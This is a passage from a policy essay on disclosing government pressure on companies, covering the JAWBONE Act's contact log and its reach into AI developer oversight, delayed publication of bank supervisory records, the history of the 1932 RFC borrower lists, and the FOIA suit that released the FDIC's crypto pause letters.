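- lawful investigation or enforcement that does not violate the First Amendment
- actions that a warrant authorises
- instructions about an agency's own use of the service, such as its official account

A company could complain through the portal, and the White House office would have 15 days to forward a valid complaint to the agency's inspector general and the same four legislators. Every two years, inspectors general would audit whether their agencies were reporting properly, including whether staff had wrongly treated communications as exempt.

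Anyone harmed by coercion could sue the agency or the official, even if the company had refused to comply. Courts could award compensation and legal costs and order the agency to stop, but could not award punitive damages. The government would have to prove that an exception applied. If it asked the court to dismiss the case early, the court could give the plaintiff 30 days to obtain evidence, and up to 30 more for good cause. The government would normally pay any damages awarded against an employee, unless the employee had acted in a "willful and wanton manner". State attorneys general could sue on behalf of residents.

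The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill 18 to 10 on 16 September 2026, as Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026) reports. Three Democrats voted with the Republicans. The committee adopted a substitute text that limited the exception for investigation and enforcement to federal law, where the original had included state law. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Masnick thought passage unlikely because the Trump administration would be the first to face the lawsuits.

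### Whether the log would cover supervision of AI developers

The logging requirement would cover much of the contact between officials and developers about AI safety, because a large part of AI safety work concerns what models say. If a federal AI overseer asked a developer to make its model refuse questions about enhancing viruses, the agency would have to log the request because it concerns potential expression from an AI system. The agency would also have to log a suggestion that the developer tighten its rules on what the model may discuss, or cut off a particular user.

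The log would omit requests unrelated to expression. An official could press a company about how it guards its model against theft, whom it employs or where it buys chips without creating an entry, so an official who wanted to punish a developer for its politics would still have many ways to do it. Requests to delay a model's release are harder to classify. They affect what the model might say to the public, but the official's concern may be a capability such as hacking.

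Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to covering AI at all. She argued that the enforcement exception would not cover ordinary safety contacts, because there are no federal AI standards to enforce. On her reading, it could be illegal for an Energy Department employee to ask a company to stop its model from explaining uranium enrichment, and the company or a user could sue. Cantwell's amendment would have removed AI providers and the portal from the bill, but the committee rejected it 15 to 13. Cruz disputed her reading but promised to work on the AI provisions.

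Cantwell's example is a better argument against the log than against the ban. A request without an explicit or implied threat is not coercion under the bill, although a company that depends on federal contracts may see a threat in almost any request. The agency would have to log the request with or without a threat, unless its contents were classified.

A federal AI safety law would solve part of this problem, but it would also let an overseer describe many requests as enforcement, which would keep them out of the log. Semafor reported that Cruz was working on such a law with Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune. The FDIC supervisors who pressed banks over payday lending were acting under their agency's general power to examine banks, and an AI supervisor with a similar power could claim that nearly every phone call was part of enforcing the law. The inspector general's audit would be the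 main check on such claims, because even the four legislators would not see the excluded communications.

Congress could avoid this by limiting the exception to communications that belong to a case an agency has formally opened against a particular company. It could require the agency to log routine supervisory communications, with their contents withheld for as long as necessary.

### What supporters expect

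The argument for the log rests partly on *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in which states and social media users accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court rejected their request for an injunction because they had not shown a sufficient link between the government's conduct and harm to them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the platforms might have removed the posts anyway. A log would show what officials had asked for and when, although it would not settle why a platform acted.

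In *The JAWBONE Act*, an American Enterprise Institute article, Calvert (2026) argues that people could search the public website to find out whether they might be victims. At present, someone whose post disappears usually cannot tell whether an official was involved. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that welcomed the bill, represents a developer in this position. Apple removed the developer's app for reporting immigration enforcement after the attorney general demanded it. EFF has had to sue separately under FOIA for the government's messages to Apple, Google and Meta.

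Masnick doubts that hidden records explain the outcome in *Murthy*, because the plaintiffs had already obtained a great deal of evidence from the government. Masnick still expects a log to be useful, because it would show that most contacts between officials and platforms are routine exchanges of information. An agency falsely accused of censorship could point to the log.

### Objections

Masnick calls the reporting requirement a possible "compliance headache". The bill covers a vast number of websites, and a health official who emails a forum about an outdated vaccine page would have to report the email. Agencies would have to do this work, and they can automate much of it for email but not for phone calls. Too many entries would also make the log harder to use, although this would matter less if readers could search it by company or official.

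Cantwell's office warned, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service, that the bill could discourage government experts from contacting AI companies about catastrophic risks. EFF also cautions against treating legitimate information-sharing as always unconstitutional. Officials have pulled back from contact with companies before. In July 2023, the State Department cancelled a regular meeting with Facebook a day after a judge in the *Murthy* litigation restricted contacts with platforms, according to the Washington Post. But the department was reacting to a court order that limited what officials could say, and the order had exceptions for national security. The episode suggests that the bill's right to sue would make officials more cautious than its log would. Congress could pass the log without the right to sue and see whether officials still talked to companies.

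Publishing a request to remove a post may expose the post's author or the person it harasses. Publishing a request about an AI model may be worse, since readers could learn which company's system gives dangerous answers before the company has fixed it. FOIA exemptions cover personal privacy, trade secrets and many law-enforcement records, but none clearly covers a dangerous chatbot answer unless it is classified. A short public entry with the details withheld for a time would reduce this risk. The bill already keeps lawful investigations off the log entirely, which protects them but leaves outsiders no numbered entry to ask about later.

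Cato dislikes the public summaries for the opposite reason. Its scholars proposed a similar system in which the public could read the actual communications, with FOIA redactions. Under this bill, a White House office would write the summaries, including those of calls by other White House staff. That office could describe a threat as an "exchange of views", and only the four legislators could check the summary against the original.

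The bill requires agencies to find communications through "reasonable efforts, including employee self-reporting", but, as Cato notes, it sets no clear punishment for officials who fail to report. Experience with earlier disclosure rules suggests that some people will avoid the log. In 2010 the New York Times reported that White House officials were meeting lobbyists at a coffee shop across the street, which kept the meetings out of the visitor log that the White House had begun to publish.

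Inspectors general could catch some omissions by comparing the log with calendars, phone records and email. A conversation in a coffee shop leaves fewer records, so they would need the company's help to find it. Companies can provide that help through the complaint process, but only when they suspect coercion, and a company that depends on the government may not want to complain. Requiring companies to log the same contacts would work better. Inspectors general could then compare the two logs and ask about any contact that appeared in only one. An official and a company could hide a conversation only if both left it out, and each would risk the other having reported it.

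## Publishing supervisory records after a delay

Outsiders can learn from a contact log that an official called a bank, but the related letters and examination reports stay secret. Under delayed disclosure, the agency also publishes those documents after a fixed period or once some event has occurred. Supporters hope that by then the bank will have fixed its problems, so publication will not start a run, and that the public will still care how officials used their power.

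Most people who want earlier publication are trying to expose weak banks rather than overbearing supervisors. Only some of their proposals would release a record of improper pressure, such as the FDIC's 2013 letter to the Chicago bank about its payday lender.

### What the proposals would release

Peter Conti-Brown encountered the secrecy rules while writing a history of bank supervision with Sean Vanatta. In a Brookings essay about the rules, Conti-Brown offers regulators three options. The most drastic is to abolish the category of confidential supervisory information. A milder one is to publish parts of the record, such as redacted examination reports or final ratings. The mildest is to keep every document and release them all after a delay. Because the present standard is "never", Conti-Brown would accept a delay of decades but would prefer one of years.

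The third option would cover the most documents, including letters in which a supervisor asks a bank to drop a customer. It would also require agencies to stop destroying old files, because they cannot release documents that no longer exist.

Brookings' *Why bank regulators should make their secret ratings public*, an excerpt from a comment letter to the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, argues for publishing every bank's composite CAMELS rating. The FDIC already publishes the combined assets of all banks rated 4 or 5 each quarter, which can reveal when one of the largest banks is rated that poorly. The total was $49 billion when the letter appeared, and each of the ten largest banks had more than $300 billion, so the increase would have identified any of them that was added. Only banks with less than about $50 billion in assets have enough peers of similar size to join the list without being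 identified.

The financial economists Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt want prompt disclosure because they think supervisors act too late. In *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings*, a 2024 post on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, they describe examiners who put off a downgrade for several quarters because they fear being wrong. Supervisors of large banks may warn of a downgrade more than once instead of imposing it. Mehran and Spatt would publish some aspects of examination ratings in real time, so that investors could put pressure on the bank and ask supervisors to justify any delay.

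Bill Dudley, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York from 2009 to 2018, favors a six-month delay before publication. His column *If Only We Knew the Problems Facing America's Banks* (2024), which appeared in Bloomberg and Financial Advisor, starts from the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, by which time the bank had accumulated more than 30 supervisory warnings. Dudley would publish the most urgent warnings, called "matters requiring immediate attention", if the problem was costly to fix or threatened the bank's profits or survival. He would also disclose agreements that stop a badly run bank from making acquisitions or entering new businesses. At present, a merger may collapse because of such an agreement without anyone explaining why.

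Dudley chose a delay because supervisors might hesitate to criticise a bank if their criticism could immediately drive away depositors. A six-month delay would let managers fix the simpler problems and start on the harder ones. Dudley believes such a rule might have prevented the Silicon Valley Bank crisis. Mehran and Spatt doubt that even full disclosure would have helped, because the supervisors' assessments of the bank were so poor.

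Ratings and urgent warnings are weak evidence of improper pressure. The Chicago letter concerned a lawful customer, and it might never have met Dudley's test. A rating is even weaker evidence, because it comes without reasons. Publishing it could also make misuse worse. When FDIC headquarters pressed staff to lower the ratings of two banks that made refund anticipation loans, depositors never found out. If the ratings had been public, outsiders might have asked why they fell, but the banks would have lost business in the meantime.

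### The OCC's 25-year rule

Under the OCC's August 2026 proposal, the agency would generally release a record that was at least 25 years old if someone requested it under FOIA. The OCC could still withhold the record if an exemption applied and it had good cause. Exemption 8 covers nearly everything in a supervisory file, so most disputes would be about what counts as good cause. The OCC gives the example of a 30-year-old document containing personal information, which it might withhold or redact.

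The OCC argues that such old records are safe to release because most of the people involved will have left, the criticisms will no longer apply to the bank, and competitors will learn little of use. Researchers could study how the agency had supervised banks, and the public could better judge its current plans. The agency asked whether a different delay would strike a better balance, and whether it should aggregate or anonymise the information first. Anonymised data would work for an economist studying ratings, but not for someone trying to find out why a particular bank had dropped a customer.

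Under the OCC's proposal, banks could share confidential information only with the recipients the rule lists, most of whom would have to sign confidentiality agreements. ABA Banking Journal's *OCC proposes new requirements for releasing confidential information* (2026) reported that banks could "publicly share" such information under certain conditions, but the proposal does not give them a right to publish it.

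Two of the OCC's proposed provisions would allow limited publication. A bank could give confidential records to a non-profit body, such as a university or a trade association, which could anonymise them, combine them with other banks' records and publish the result. The rule would also permit an "anonymized anecdote" that does not reveal any person's affairs. The proposed definition of "person" excludes the OCC, so a bank could apparently describe what the agency had asked for, provided nobody could identify the bank or the customer.

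A bank's notes of an examiner's phone call would remain confidential, because the proposal lifts confidentiality from records that a bank creates for its own business purposes but not from summaries of a supervisor's feedback. The OCC is also considering whether to let banks share confidential records with one another, partly to promote government accountability. Two banks that had each heard that headquarters was "uncomfortable" with the same coin dealer could then compare what they were told. But they might have to send the OCC a copy of whatever they shared within 15 days, which could discourage a bank that feared its supervisor from sharing.

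### Delays already in force

The Federal Reserve already publishes some confidential records after a delay. Its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, releases transcripts of its meetings after about five years. The Fed publishes each calendar year's transcripts together, so the public waits about six years for a January meeting and about five for a December one. Staff first remove some confidential material, such as information about foreign officials and individual firms. No statute requires the five-year lag. The committee adopted it in the 1990s under pressure from Congress and could change it.

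Congress did set a timetable for disclosing loans from the discount window, the facility through which the Fed routinely lends to banks. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Fed must publish each borrower's name and the loan's amount, interest rate and collateral at the end of the eighth calendar quarter after the quarter of the loan. That is 24 to 27 months after the loan. For special emergency programmes, the Fed must publish the names within a year of ending the programme. Congress passed these rules while news organisations were suing for the names of banks that had borrowed during the 2008 crisis.

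The rules for classified documents are closer to the OCC's proposal. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, automatically declassifies most records of permanent historical value after 25 years. It allows some information to stay secret longer, including the identities of confidential human sources and key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction.

### The 1932 lists and the banking panic

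Fear of publication stems in large part from the Great Depression. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a government lender, began making confidential loans to banks in February 1932 and used secret codes to communicate with its local agencies. On 22 August the clerk of the House of Representatives began publishing partial lists of borrowers, surprising the banks. More lists followed, the longest in January 1933. By early March so many banks were failing that the government closed every bank in the country for several days.

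Atlee Pomerene, the RFC's chairman, called publication "the most damnable and vicious thing that was ever done". Many historians agreed that it did serious damage. Mathewson (1986), in *From Confidential Supervision to Market Discipline*, cites Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, who held that publication often led to runs and made banks reluctant to borrow. Two other economists, Keehn and Smiley, compared the lists with the names of closed banks and concluded that publication may have contributed to 264 closures between March 1932 and March 1933.

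A bank that needed an emergency loan was already in trouble, however, and might have closed even without publication. Butkiewicz, in *The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, the gold standard, and the banking panic*, tried to separate the effect of publication from that of existing trouble by comparing states. If publication caused runs, more banks should have closed in states where the lists named a larger share of them. Butkiewicz tracked closures from September 1932 to February 1933 and allowed for falling farm incomes and for closures earlier in 1932. Publication increased failures, but the increase was small relative to the number of banks named. Butkiewicz traces the final panic to Michigan, which closed its banks in February 1933 and frightened depositors elsewhere.

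Comparing states can capture runs that spread from named banks to their neighbours, but it cannot show what happened to each bank. Sriya Anbil, in *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017), compared named banks with RFC borrowers left off the partial lists. Both groups had needed loans, so this is a fairer test than comparing named banks with all other banks. Depositors withdrew more from the named banks, but the stigma faded for banks named early once later lists named others.

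*Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities* (Anbil and Vossmeyer, 2017) follows banks in the Fed's south-eastern district from January 1931 to September 1933. The comparison group is banks that borrowed only from the discount window, whose names stayed secret. Relative to that group, banks whose names were published saw their loan portfolios shrink by 15.3 percentage points and their holdings of bonds and other securities by 9.8. Banks that kept borrowing from the RFC saw smaller falls of 5.5 and 5.2 points. The named banks may have been weaker to begin with, so publication may not explain the whole difference.

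Publication also led some banks to switch to the discount window, while others stayed with the RFC despite the risk of exposure. *The Quality of Banks at Stigmatized Lending Facilities* (Anbil and Vossmeyer, 2019) found that only weaker banks with smaller reserves of liquid assets then used the RFC, while the discount window attracted stronger ones. A bank might likewise stop asking its examiner for advice if the request would soon become public.

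The 1932 lists therefore probably hurt the banks they named without causing the national panic. But the clerk published the first list within weeks of the loans, during a depression and before federal deposit insurance existed. Depositors would have less to fear if an agency waited several years before publishing.

An episode in New York suggests that deposit insurance affects how depositors respond to disclosure. After the national bank holiday of 1933, New York's regulators stopped publishing state-chartered banks' balance sheets for two years, but the national banks' regulator did not. Anderson and Copeland (2019), in *Information Management in Times of Crisis*, found that the state banks lost significantly fewer deposits than the national banks in 1933. In 1934, when federal deposit insurance began, deposits in the two groups started to follow similar patterns.

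Once the public learns that a bank is weak, the damage can last. The government reopened banks in stages after the 1933 closure, and those that reopened late looked suspect. Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer (2023), in *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions*, found that this stigma lasted for a decade. It moved money from those banks to banks with better reputations, but had no measurable effect on how fast local economies recovered.

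### How markets have reacted since

Later disclosures did less damage. In 2009 US supervisors tested whether the 19 largest bank holding companies could survive a worse recession, and published each company's results. Ten needed more capital, about $75 billion in total. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, economists at the New York Fed, studied share prices around the announcement and found that investors had largely worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Banks with unexpectedly large shortfalls lost more value. The economists concluded that the results helped calm the panic. But the government had also promised capital to any bank that could not raise it privately, and supervisors publishing an ordinary examination report would not make that promise.

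The Brookings letter cites Boston Fed research by Jordan, Peek and Rosengren on the disclosure of enforcement actions against troubled US banks. They found that better disclosure during a banking crisis had not been destabilising and had helped investors to discipline the banks. Formal enforcement actions are good evidence here, because the public learns from them that a supervisor has found something seriously wrong.

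Mehran and Spatt go further and call the fear of runs "likely a myth". They point to two leaks, neither of which caused a run. One in July 2024 revealed that 11 of 22 large banks had a mediocre rating for operational risk, and one in October 2023 concerned regional banks. The 2024 leak is weak evidence, because depositors could not tell from a count which banks to leave.

Runs still happen when the news concerns one vulnerable bank. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced a large loss on its bonds, and the next day customers withdrew $42 billion. Most of its deposits exceeded the insurance limit. But the bank itself announced the loss, so supervisory secrecy could not have stopped the run. Mathewson recounts an older case from a 1908 article, in which a newspaper reported that a New York bank employee had fled with a large sum and that accountants were secretly working at night to find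 out how much. Customers ran on the bank, although the employee was on sick leave and the "accountants" were workmen repairing the fixtures.

These studies concern information about a bank's health. None of them measured what happens when the public learns that a supervisor asked a healthy bank to drop a customer. That news should worry depositors much less, although it could embarrass the bank or harm the customer.

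### Do people speak less freely if they expect publication?

Confidential conversations seldom leave a transcript, so researchers can rarely tell whether publicity changes them. The Federal Open Market Committee is an exception. Staff had long taped its meetings to help them write the minutes, but members generally believed that nobody kept a full record. In October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Fed for more openness, members learned that typed transcripts existed. The Fed soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Researchers could then compare what members said before and after they expected their words to be published.

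Meade and Stasavage (2008) examined meetings from 1989 to 1997. They recorded whether members spoke against Chairman Alan Greenspan's interest-rate proposal, as well as how they voted. Members became less likely to voice disagreement after 1993. The transcripts may not explain all of this change, because other things changed at about the same time. In February 1994, for example, the Fed began announcing its interest-rate decisions immediately.

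Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) dealt with this problem by comparing newer members with experienced ones. Newer members had more of a reputation to build, so the prospect of publication should have affected them more, whereas other changes at the Fed should have affected everyone. The economists used software to sort members' statements in meetings from 1987 to 2006 by topic. After 1993, newer members cited more figures and covered more topics when the committee discussed the economy, which suggests they prepared better. When the committee discussed what it should do, newer members covered fewer topics and engaged less with their colleagues. They also became more influential, as measured by how far other members took up the topics they had raised. This suggests that better preparation outweighed the loss of open debate.

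A five-year delay was thus short enough to change how people spoke, but the change was not all bad. A banker talking to an examiner, however, has more to lose than the Fed's policymakers did when talking to colleagues. In a 2008 theoretical paper, the economist Edward Prescott argued that publication would give bankers more reason to mislead their supervisors. Mehran and Spatt reply that supervisors could impose heavier penalties for lying, and that Prescott's model leaves out the benefits of publication. Regulators set a small precedent in the 1990s when they began telling banks their own CAMELS ratings. Opponents had warned that this would harm supervision, but the research cited in the Brookings letter found no loss of effectiveness.

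Agencies could publish letters to banks sooner than internal emails. The official who writes a letter already expects the bank to read it and perhaps to complain, so later publication changes the audience less. Publication is more likely to make officials less candid in internal emails. The Chicago supervisor who admitted that the FDIC had little legal basis for its demand would probably not have written this down if the public could read it five years later. An inspector general could still read such emails without their authors knowing in advance that anyone would.

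### An illustration: choosing a publication date

The figures in this illustration are invented. Suppose that publishing a supervisory letter on the day an official sends it would do harm H0, and that this harm decays exponentially at an annual rate a. Publishing after t years then does harm H0·e^(-at). The letter's value in holding officials to account starts at V0 and decays at an annual rate b, so after t years it is V0·e^(-bt).

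Let H0 = 10, V0 = 4, a = 1 and b = 0.25, with time in years and harm and value in the same arbitrary units. Harm starts higher but falls by about 63 per cent a year, while value falls by about 22 per cent. The two are equal when

t = ln(H0/V0) / (a − b) = ln(2.5) / 0.75 ≈ 1.2 years.

Before that date, publication does more harm than good. The best date comes later, because for some time each extra month of waiting still removes more harm than value. The net gain, which is value minus harm, peaks at

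t = ln(aH0/bV0) / (a − b) = ln(10) / 0.75 ≈ 3.1 years.

| Delay | Harm | Value | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 4.0 | −6.0 |
| 6 months (Dudley's proposal) | 6.1 | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| 2 years (roughly the discount window) | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 3.1 years (the best date) | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 years (roughly the Fed's transcripts) | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 25 years (the OCC's proposal) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

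The net gains come from unrounded figures. On these numbers, a two-year delay does about as well as a five-year one, and a 25-year delay is safe but almost worthless. Six months is too soon only because the harm fades fairly slowly. If the bank could fix its problem quickly, so that a = 4, harm would fall to about 1.4 after six months while value was still 3.5, and Dudley's six-month delay would be long enough.

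The result depends even more on what the letter contains. Suppose the agency removed everything about the bank's finances and published only the request to drop a customer. The initial harm might then be 1 instead of 10, and with the other numbers unchanged, it would be best to publish immediately. An agency could therefore publish its officials' requests soon after they make them, and information about the bank's weaknesses from the same file years later.

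For some records, no publication date works, because the harm from publishing starts higher than the value and fades no faster. With a and b both at 0.25, for example, harm would always be two and a half times value. Harm might always exceed value for a report on a software flaw that banks cannot repair, or for instructions for getting an AI model to help make a weapon. These records need a private reviewer, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee, who can check what officials did without publishing the records.

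In practice, harm and value do not follow smooth curves. An old report on a bank's weak controls could become dangerous again during a panic. The decade of stigma after 1933 does not show that *a* is small, because the public learned which banks had reopened late at the time, and the damage then lasted. Publishing the same fact for the first time ten years later might have hurt nobody. The formula also leaves out the effect on candour, which begins before publication, when people learn that it is coming.

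### Delays that outlast the officials

A letter can become much less useful for accountability once the official who wrote it leaves office. A president's term is four years, and the Comptroller of the Currency and the FDIC's chairman are appointed for five. With a two-year delay, the public would see letters from the first half of a president's term before the term ended, but with a five-year delay it would see none of them until the president had left office, unless the president won a second term. Prosecutors must also bring charges for most federal crimes within five years, so evidence of a crime could come out too late to use.

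The FDIC wrote to the Chicago bank in early 2013. With a six-month delay, the letter would have come out that summer or autumn, shortly after the bank gave in. With a two-year delay, it would have appeared in early 2015, when the administration that had launched Operation Choke Point was still in office. With a five-year delay, it would have appeared in 2018, under a different president. Under a rule like the OCC's, a historian could ask for it in 2038.

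One reason the OCC gives for releasing records after 25 years is that the people involved will have left and so will no longer be afraid to speak. But by then nobody can discipline them or refuse to promote them, so the prospect of release is a very weak deterrent to an official deciding today whether to press a bank. Historians would still learn how supervisors behave, and Congress could change the law as a result.

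Agencies could publish most records after a fixed delay but release some earlier. They might release an official's requests to banks before the Senate votes on appointing that official to a higher post, with details of the banks' finances removed. Short log entries could come out even sooner, since the JAWBONE Act would require agencies to report such entries at least every 120 days. However, tying release to a nomination invites political fights, and opponents might delay the nomination to obtain files.

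A new administration may also want to publish its predecessor's letters while keeping its own secret. The OCC's proposal would not prevent this, because the agency could release confidential information whenever it considered disclosure "necessary or appropriate". If every letter had a fixed publication date, the new administration's letters would at least be published eventually, and everyone writing a letter would know that it would become public.

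### Trading ahead of release

If a damaging report will become public on a known date, anyone who reads it early can sell the bank's shares first. The website Future of Capitalism raised this objection to Dudley's six-month delay. Early selling might reveal some of the information through the share price, but it would also undermine the delay, because a falling price could alarm depositors before managers had fixed anything.

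Insiders can already trade illegally on secret ratings. A fixed publication date would make this more tempting, because they would know roughly when the price will move. The OCC's proposal would also give more people early access by letting banks show records to contractors, job candidates and up to three possible merger partners without the agency's approval. A 25-year delay would put the release too far off to be worth trading on, but a six-month delay combined with wider sharing would be riskier.

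A supervisory request about a bank's customer can also move markets, though it may affect the customer's share price rather than the bank's. Someone who knew that regulators were pressing several banks to drop a listed payday lender could bet against the lender before the letters were published. Agencies could reduce the risk of such trading by listing everyone who had seen a record and barring them from trading in the affected companies until its release. Publishing sooner would also shorten the period in which anyone could trade on the record.

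*Future of Capitalism* argues that the delay probably wouldn't reassure depositors. Those who learned that their bank had been in trouble six months earlier might not believe that it had recovered, since managers and regulators would both want to announce that the problem was fixed even if it wasn't. Likewise, in cases of pressure on customers, an agency might withdraw a demand just before publication and present it as an old mistake. Publishing all the letters, with their dates, would make this harder.

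### Who can extend a delay

Officials should not have sole authority to postpone the release of records that would embarrass them. Under the OCC's proposal, the agency itself would decide whether it had good cause to withhold a 25-year-old document. A requester could challenge the refusal in court, but would first have to know enough about the document to ask for it.

Congress gave the Fed less discretion over disclosing discount-window loans. The Fed's chair may publish borrowers' names early if this would serve the public interest without harming the lending programme, but may not publish them late. For emergency programmes, the one-year wait before publication starts when the programme ends. To stop the Fed from delaying that start by keeping an unused programme open, the law treats a programme as ended once the Fed has made no loans under it for 24 months.

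Under Executive Order 13526, an agency that wants to keep records classified beyond 25 years must submit its reasons to an interagency panel, which can reject them. The panel's members come from departments such as State, Defense and Justice, so they may sympathise with secrecy, but they have less reason to protect a particular official at another agency.

Presidents can be poor judges of when to end a delay. In 1992 Congress ordered that all records on President Kennedy's assassination be released within 25 years, unless the president certified that an identifiable harm outweighed the public interest. When the deadline arrived in October 2017, President Trump postponed the release of some records, and President Biden later extended the delay several times. Many records remained secret until 2025, more than 60 years after the assassination.

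For supervisory letters, Congress could let an agency apply for one fixed-length extension of the publication delay. Someone outside the agency would decide whether to grant it, and the agency would have to publish a notice giving the number of letters withheld, the general reason and the new release date. If the agency still thought a letter too dangerous to publish when the extension ran out, it would have to give the full text to its inspector general and the congressional committees that oversee it.

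## Forcing release through freedom-of-information suits

An outsider who does not want to wait for a publication date can request a record under FOIA and sue if the agency refuses. Despite the breadth of Exemption 8, a suit by the crypto exchange Coinbase led the FDIC to release letters in 2024 and 2025 in which it had asked banks to pause crypto-related activity.

### From request to court order

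Anyone can file a FOIA request without giving a reason. The agency generally has 20 working days to answer. If it refuses, it must say which exemption it relies on, and the requester can appeal within the agency. A requester who loses that appeal, or gets no answer by the deadline, can sue in a federal district court.

In court, the agency has to justify its refusal, and the judge decides the matter afresh. The requester is at a disadvantage because they have never seen the records, so judges often order the agency to produce a Vaughn index. The index, named after a 1973 case, lists each withheld record and the exemption the agency claims for it. If the index leaves doubts, the judge can read the records privately and compare the redactions with the text they cover. The judge can then order the agency to release all or part of a record.

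Since 2016, an agency withholding records under an exemption has also had to reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, unless another law forbids disclosure. It must also release whatever it can safely separate from the rest. In *Leopold v. DOJ* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia identified the security of banks as the main interest behind Exemption 8 and their relationship with supervisors as the second; sparing officials embarrassment is not a protected interest.

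Judges sometimes rejected Exemption 8 claims even before 2016. According to the Department of Justice's summary of *McKinley v. FDIC* (2010), the FDIC had withheld board minutes and staff memoranda. The judge found that the agency had not explained whether these documents contained anything from an examination report.

A requester who "substantially prevailed" can ask the court to make the agency pay their legal fees. The judge has complete discretion over whether to award them, according to *Attorney Fees*, a chapter of the Justice Department's guide to FOIA. Under a later amendment, a requester can qualify even if the agency gives up the records voluntarily after being sued, so a fee payment does not prove that a court forced the release.

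### *History Associates v. FDIC*

In October 2023 the FDIC's inspector general published a report that mentioned the pause letters. The following month History Associates, a research firm working for Coinbase, asked the FDIC for copies. The FDIC refused in January 2024, as Blockworks reported, and later rejected an appeal. The Block's *Coinbase sues SEC, FDIC over FOIA requests* quotes the FDIC's reason from the complaint, which was that releasing the letters would "intrude into the heart of the communications between financial institutions and their regulator".

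History Associates sued on 27 June 2024 and filed a second suit that day against the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Both cases went to Judge Ana Reyes, and Coinbase has published their dockets.

At a hearing on 18 September, Reyes ordered the FDIC to produce a Vaughn index within a month. Coinbase's chief legal officer testified to a House subcommittee that the judge had told the FDIC to hand over redacted letters within 30 days, and that the agency failed to do so (*Testimony of Paul Grewal*, 2025). The written order mentions only the index, but a second order, on 4 November, refers to instructions given at the September hearing and requires the FDIC to redact and produce the 23 letters it had found. Reyes may have said more at the hearing than the first order recorded.

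The FDIC gave History Associates the redacted letters in November, and they became public in a court filing on 6 December, according to Orrick's *Lawsuit reveals crypto “Pause Letters” issued by FDIC* (2024). Banking Dive could already quote the FDIC asking a bank to "pause all crypto asset-related activity", so Grewal exaggerated when he called the letters nearly incomprehensible. But readers often could not tell what the bank had wanted to do, so they could not judge whether the request was reasonable.

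Judge Reyes then read four of the letters without redactions. On 12 December she criticised an apparent "lack of good-faith effort" and told the FDIC that it "cannot simply blanket redact everything that is not an article or preposition". The agency had until 3 January 2025 to redo the redactions and had to be ready to defend each one to her in private.

The FDIC met that deadline with versions that people could follow. It also released two more letters, bringing the total to 25 letters sent to 24 institutions. Some of the earlier redactions had little justification. For example, the FDIC blacked out the date an examination began in the November version, then restored it in January.

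Later in January, History Associates, citing purported whistleblowers, complained that the FDIC had not searched thoroughly. On 22 January Reyes ordered the agency to produce any other pause letters by 7 February. By then a new president had taken office and Travis Hill, a critic of the FDIC's approach to crypto, had become the agency's acting chairman. On 5 February the FDIC released 175 documents, including correspondence with banks that had never received a pause letter.

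The FDIC produced another batch of documents on 21 February. In a letter to Coinbase's lawyers, the FDIC (2025) said that on 14 March it had reissued this batch with fewer redactions, added two documents and finished its search. It had found 185 documents totalling 752 pages, and still withheld parts of them.

The case continued because History Associates had amended its complaint to also challenge how the FDIC handled FOIA requests. The two sides tried to settle informally, but The Daily Hodl (2025) reported that Coinbase accused the agency of not cooperating, and the litigation resumed in April. In May Reyes ordered the FDIC to search for its policies on answering FOIA requests and to hand over staff training materials from the previous three years. In July the FDIC asked the judge to rule in its favour on the letters and dismiss the challenge to its practices.

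The parties settled after a November 2025 hearing on those requests. The FDIC paid $188,440 in legal fees and promised not to withhold supervisory records as a category. It may still withhold particular records or passages, but it should have to consider each one individually, which Coinbase accused it of failing to do in 2024.

### How long the letters stayed secret

The first letter that the FDIC released was dated 11 March 2022. Nearly 34 months passed before the public could read it properly.

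| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Before the inspector general's report | 11 March 2022 to 17 October 2023 | 19 months |
| Request, refusal and appeal | 17 October 2023 to 27 June 2024 | 8 months |
| Suit, up to the readable release | 27 June 2024 to 3 January 2025 | 6 months |

The lawsuit accounted for the smallest part of the delay. Over half of that delay passed before the inspector general's report gave outsiders something specific to request. Other letters from 2022 were released after at least two years, and the last of the 25, dated 5 May 2023, was released after 20 months.

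A rule requiring publication after two years would have released the first letter in March 2024, ten months before the suit did and at no cost to Coinbase. It would have released the last letter in May 2025, four months after the suit did. A suit can therefore be faster than delayed disclosure, but nobody can predict whether or when it will succeed.

### What the FDIC asked banks to do

Most of the letters Grewal quotes concern products a bank wanted to offer its customers. In April 2022, for example, the FDIC asked a bank to pause a plan to let customers buy Bitcoin and Ethereum through its mobile app. A request from October 2022 concerned a bank's own investments. The bank had bought three kinds of crypto-asset and exchanged less than $25,000 worth of them for non-fungible tokens, which are digital certificates of ownership. The FDIC asked it to buy no more until a review was complete.

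A letter of 21 October 2022, which the FDIC released almost in full, shows how long a bank could spend on such a plan. The bank first presented its Bitcoin service to the agency in May 2021. It gave an update in April 2022, answered follow-up questions and reported in August that it had begun testing. In October the FDIC sent further questions, started an examination and asked the bank not to launch the service until the review was over, but gave no date for finishing it. The FDIC also warned the bank's board not to disclose the letter "in any manner".

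The letters contain no instructions to close crypto companies' ordinary bank accounts. Banking Dive concluded that they did not appear to support the industry's claim that the FDIC had ordered banks to drop crypto firms. Law360's *History Associates Incorporated v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* reported that the FDIC had "stopped short of scrutinizing" traditional services to these customers.

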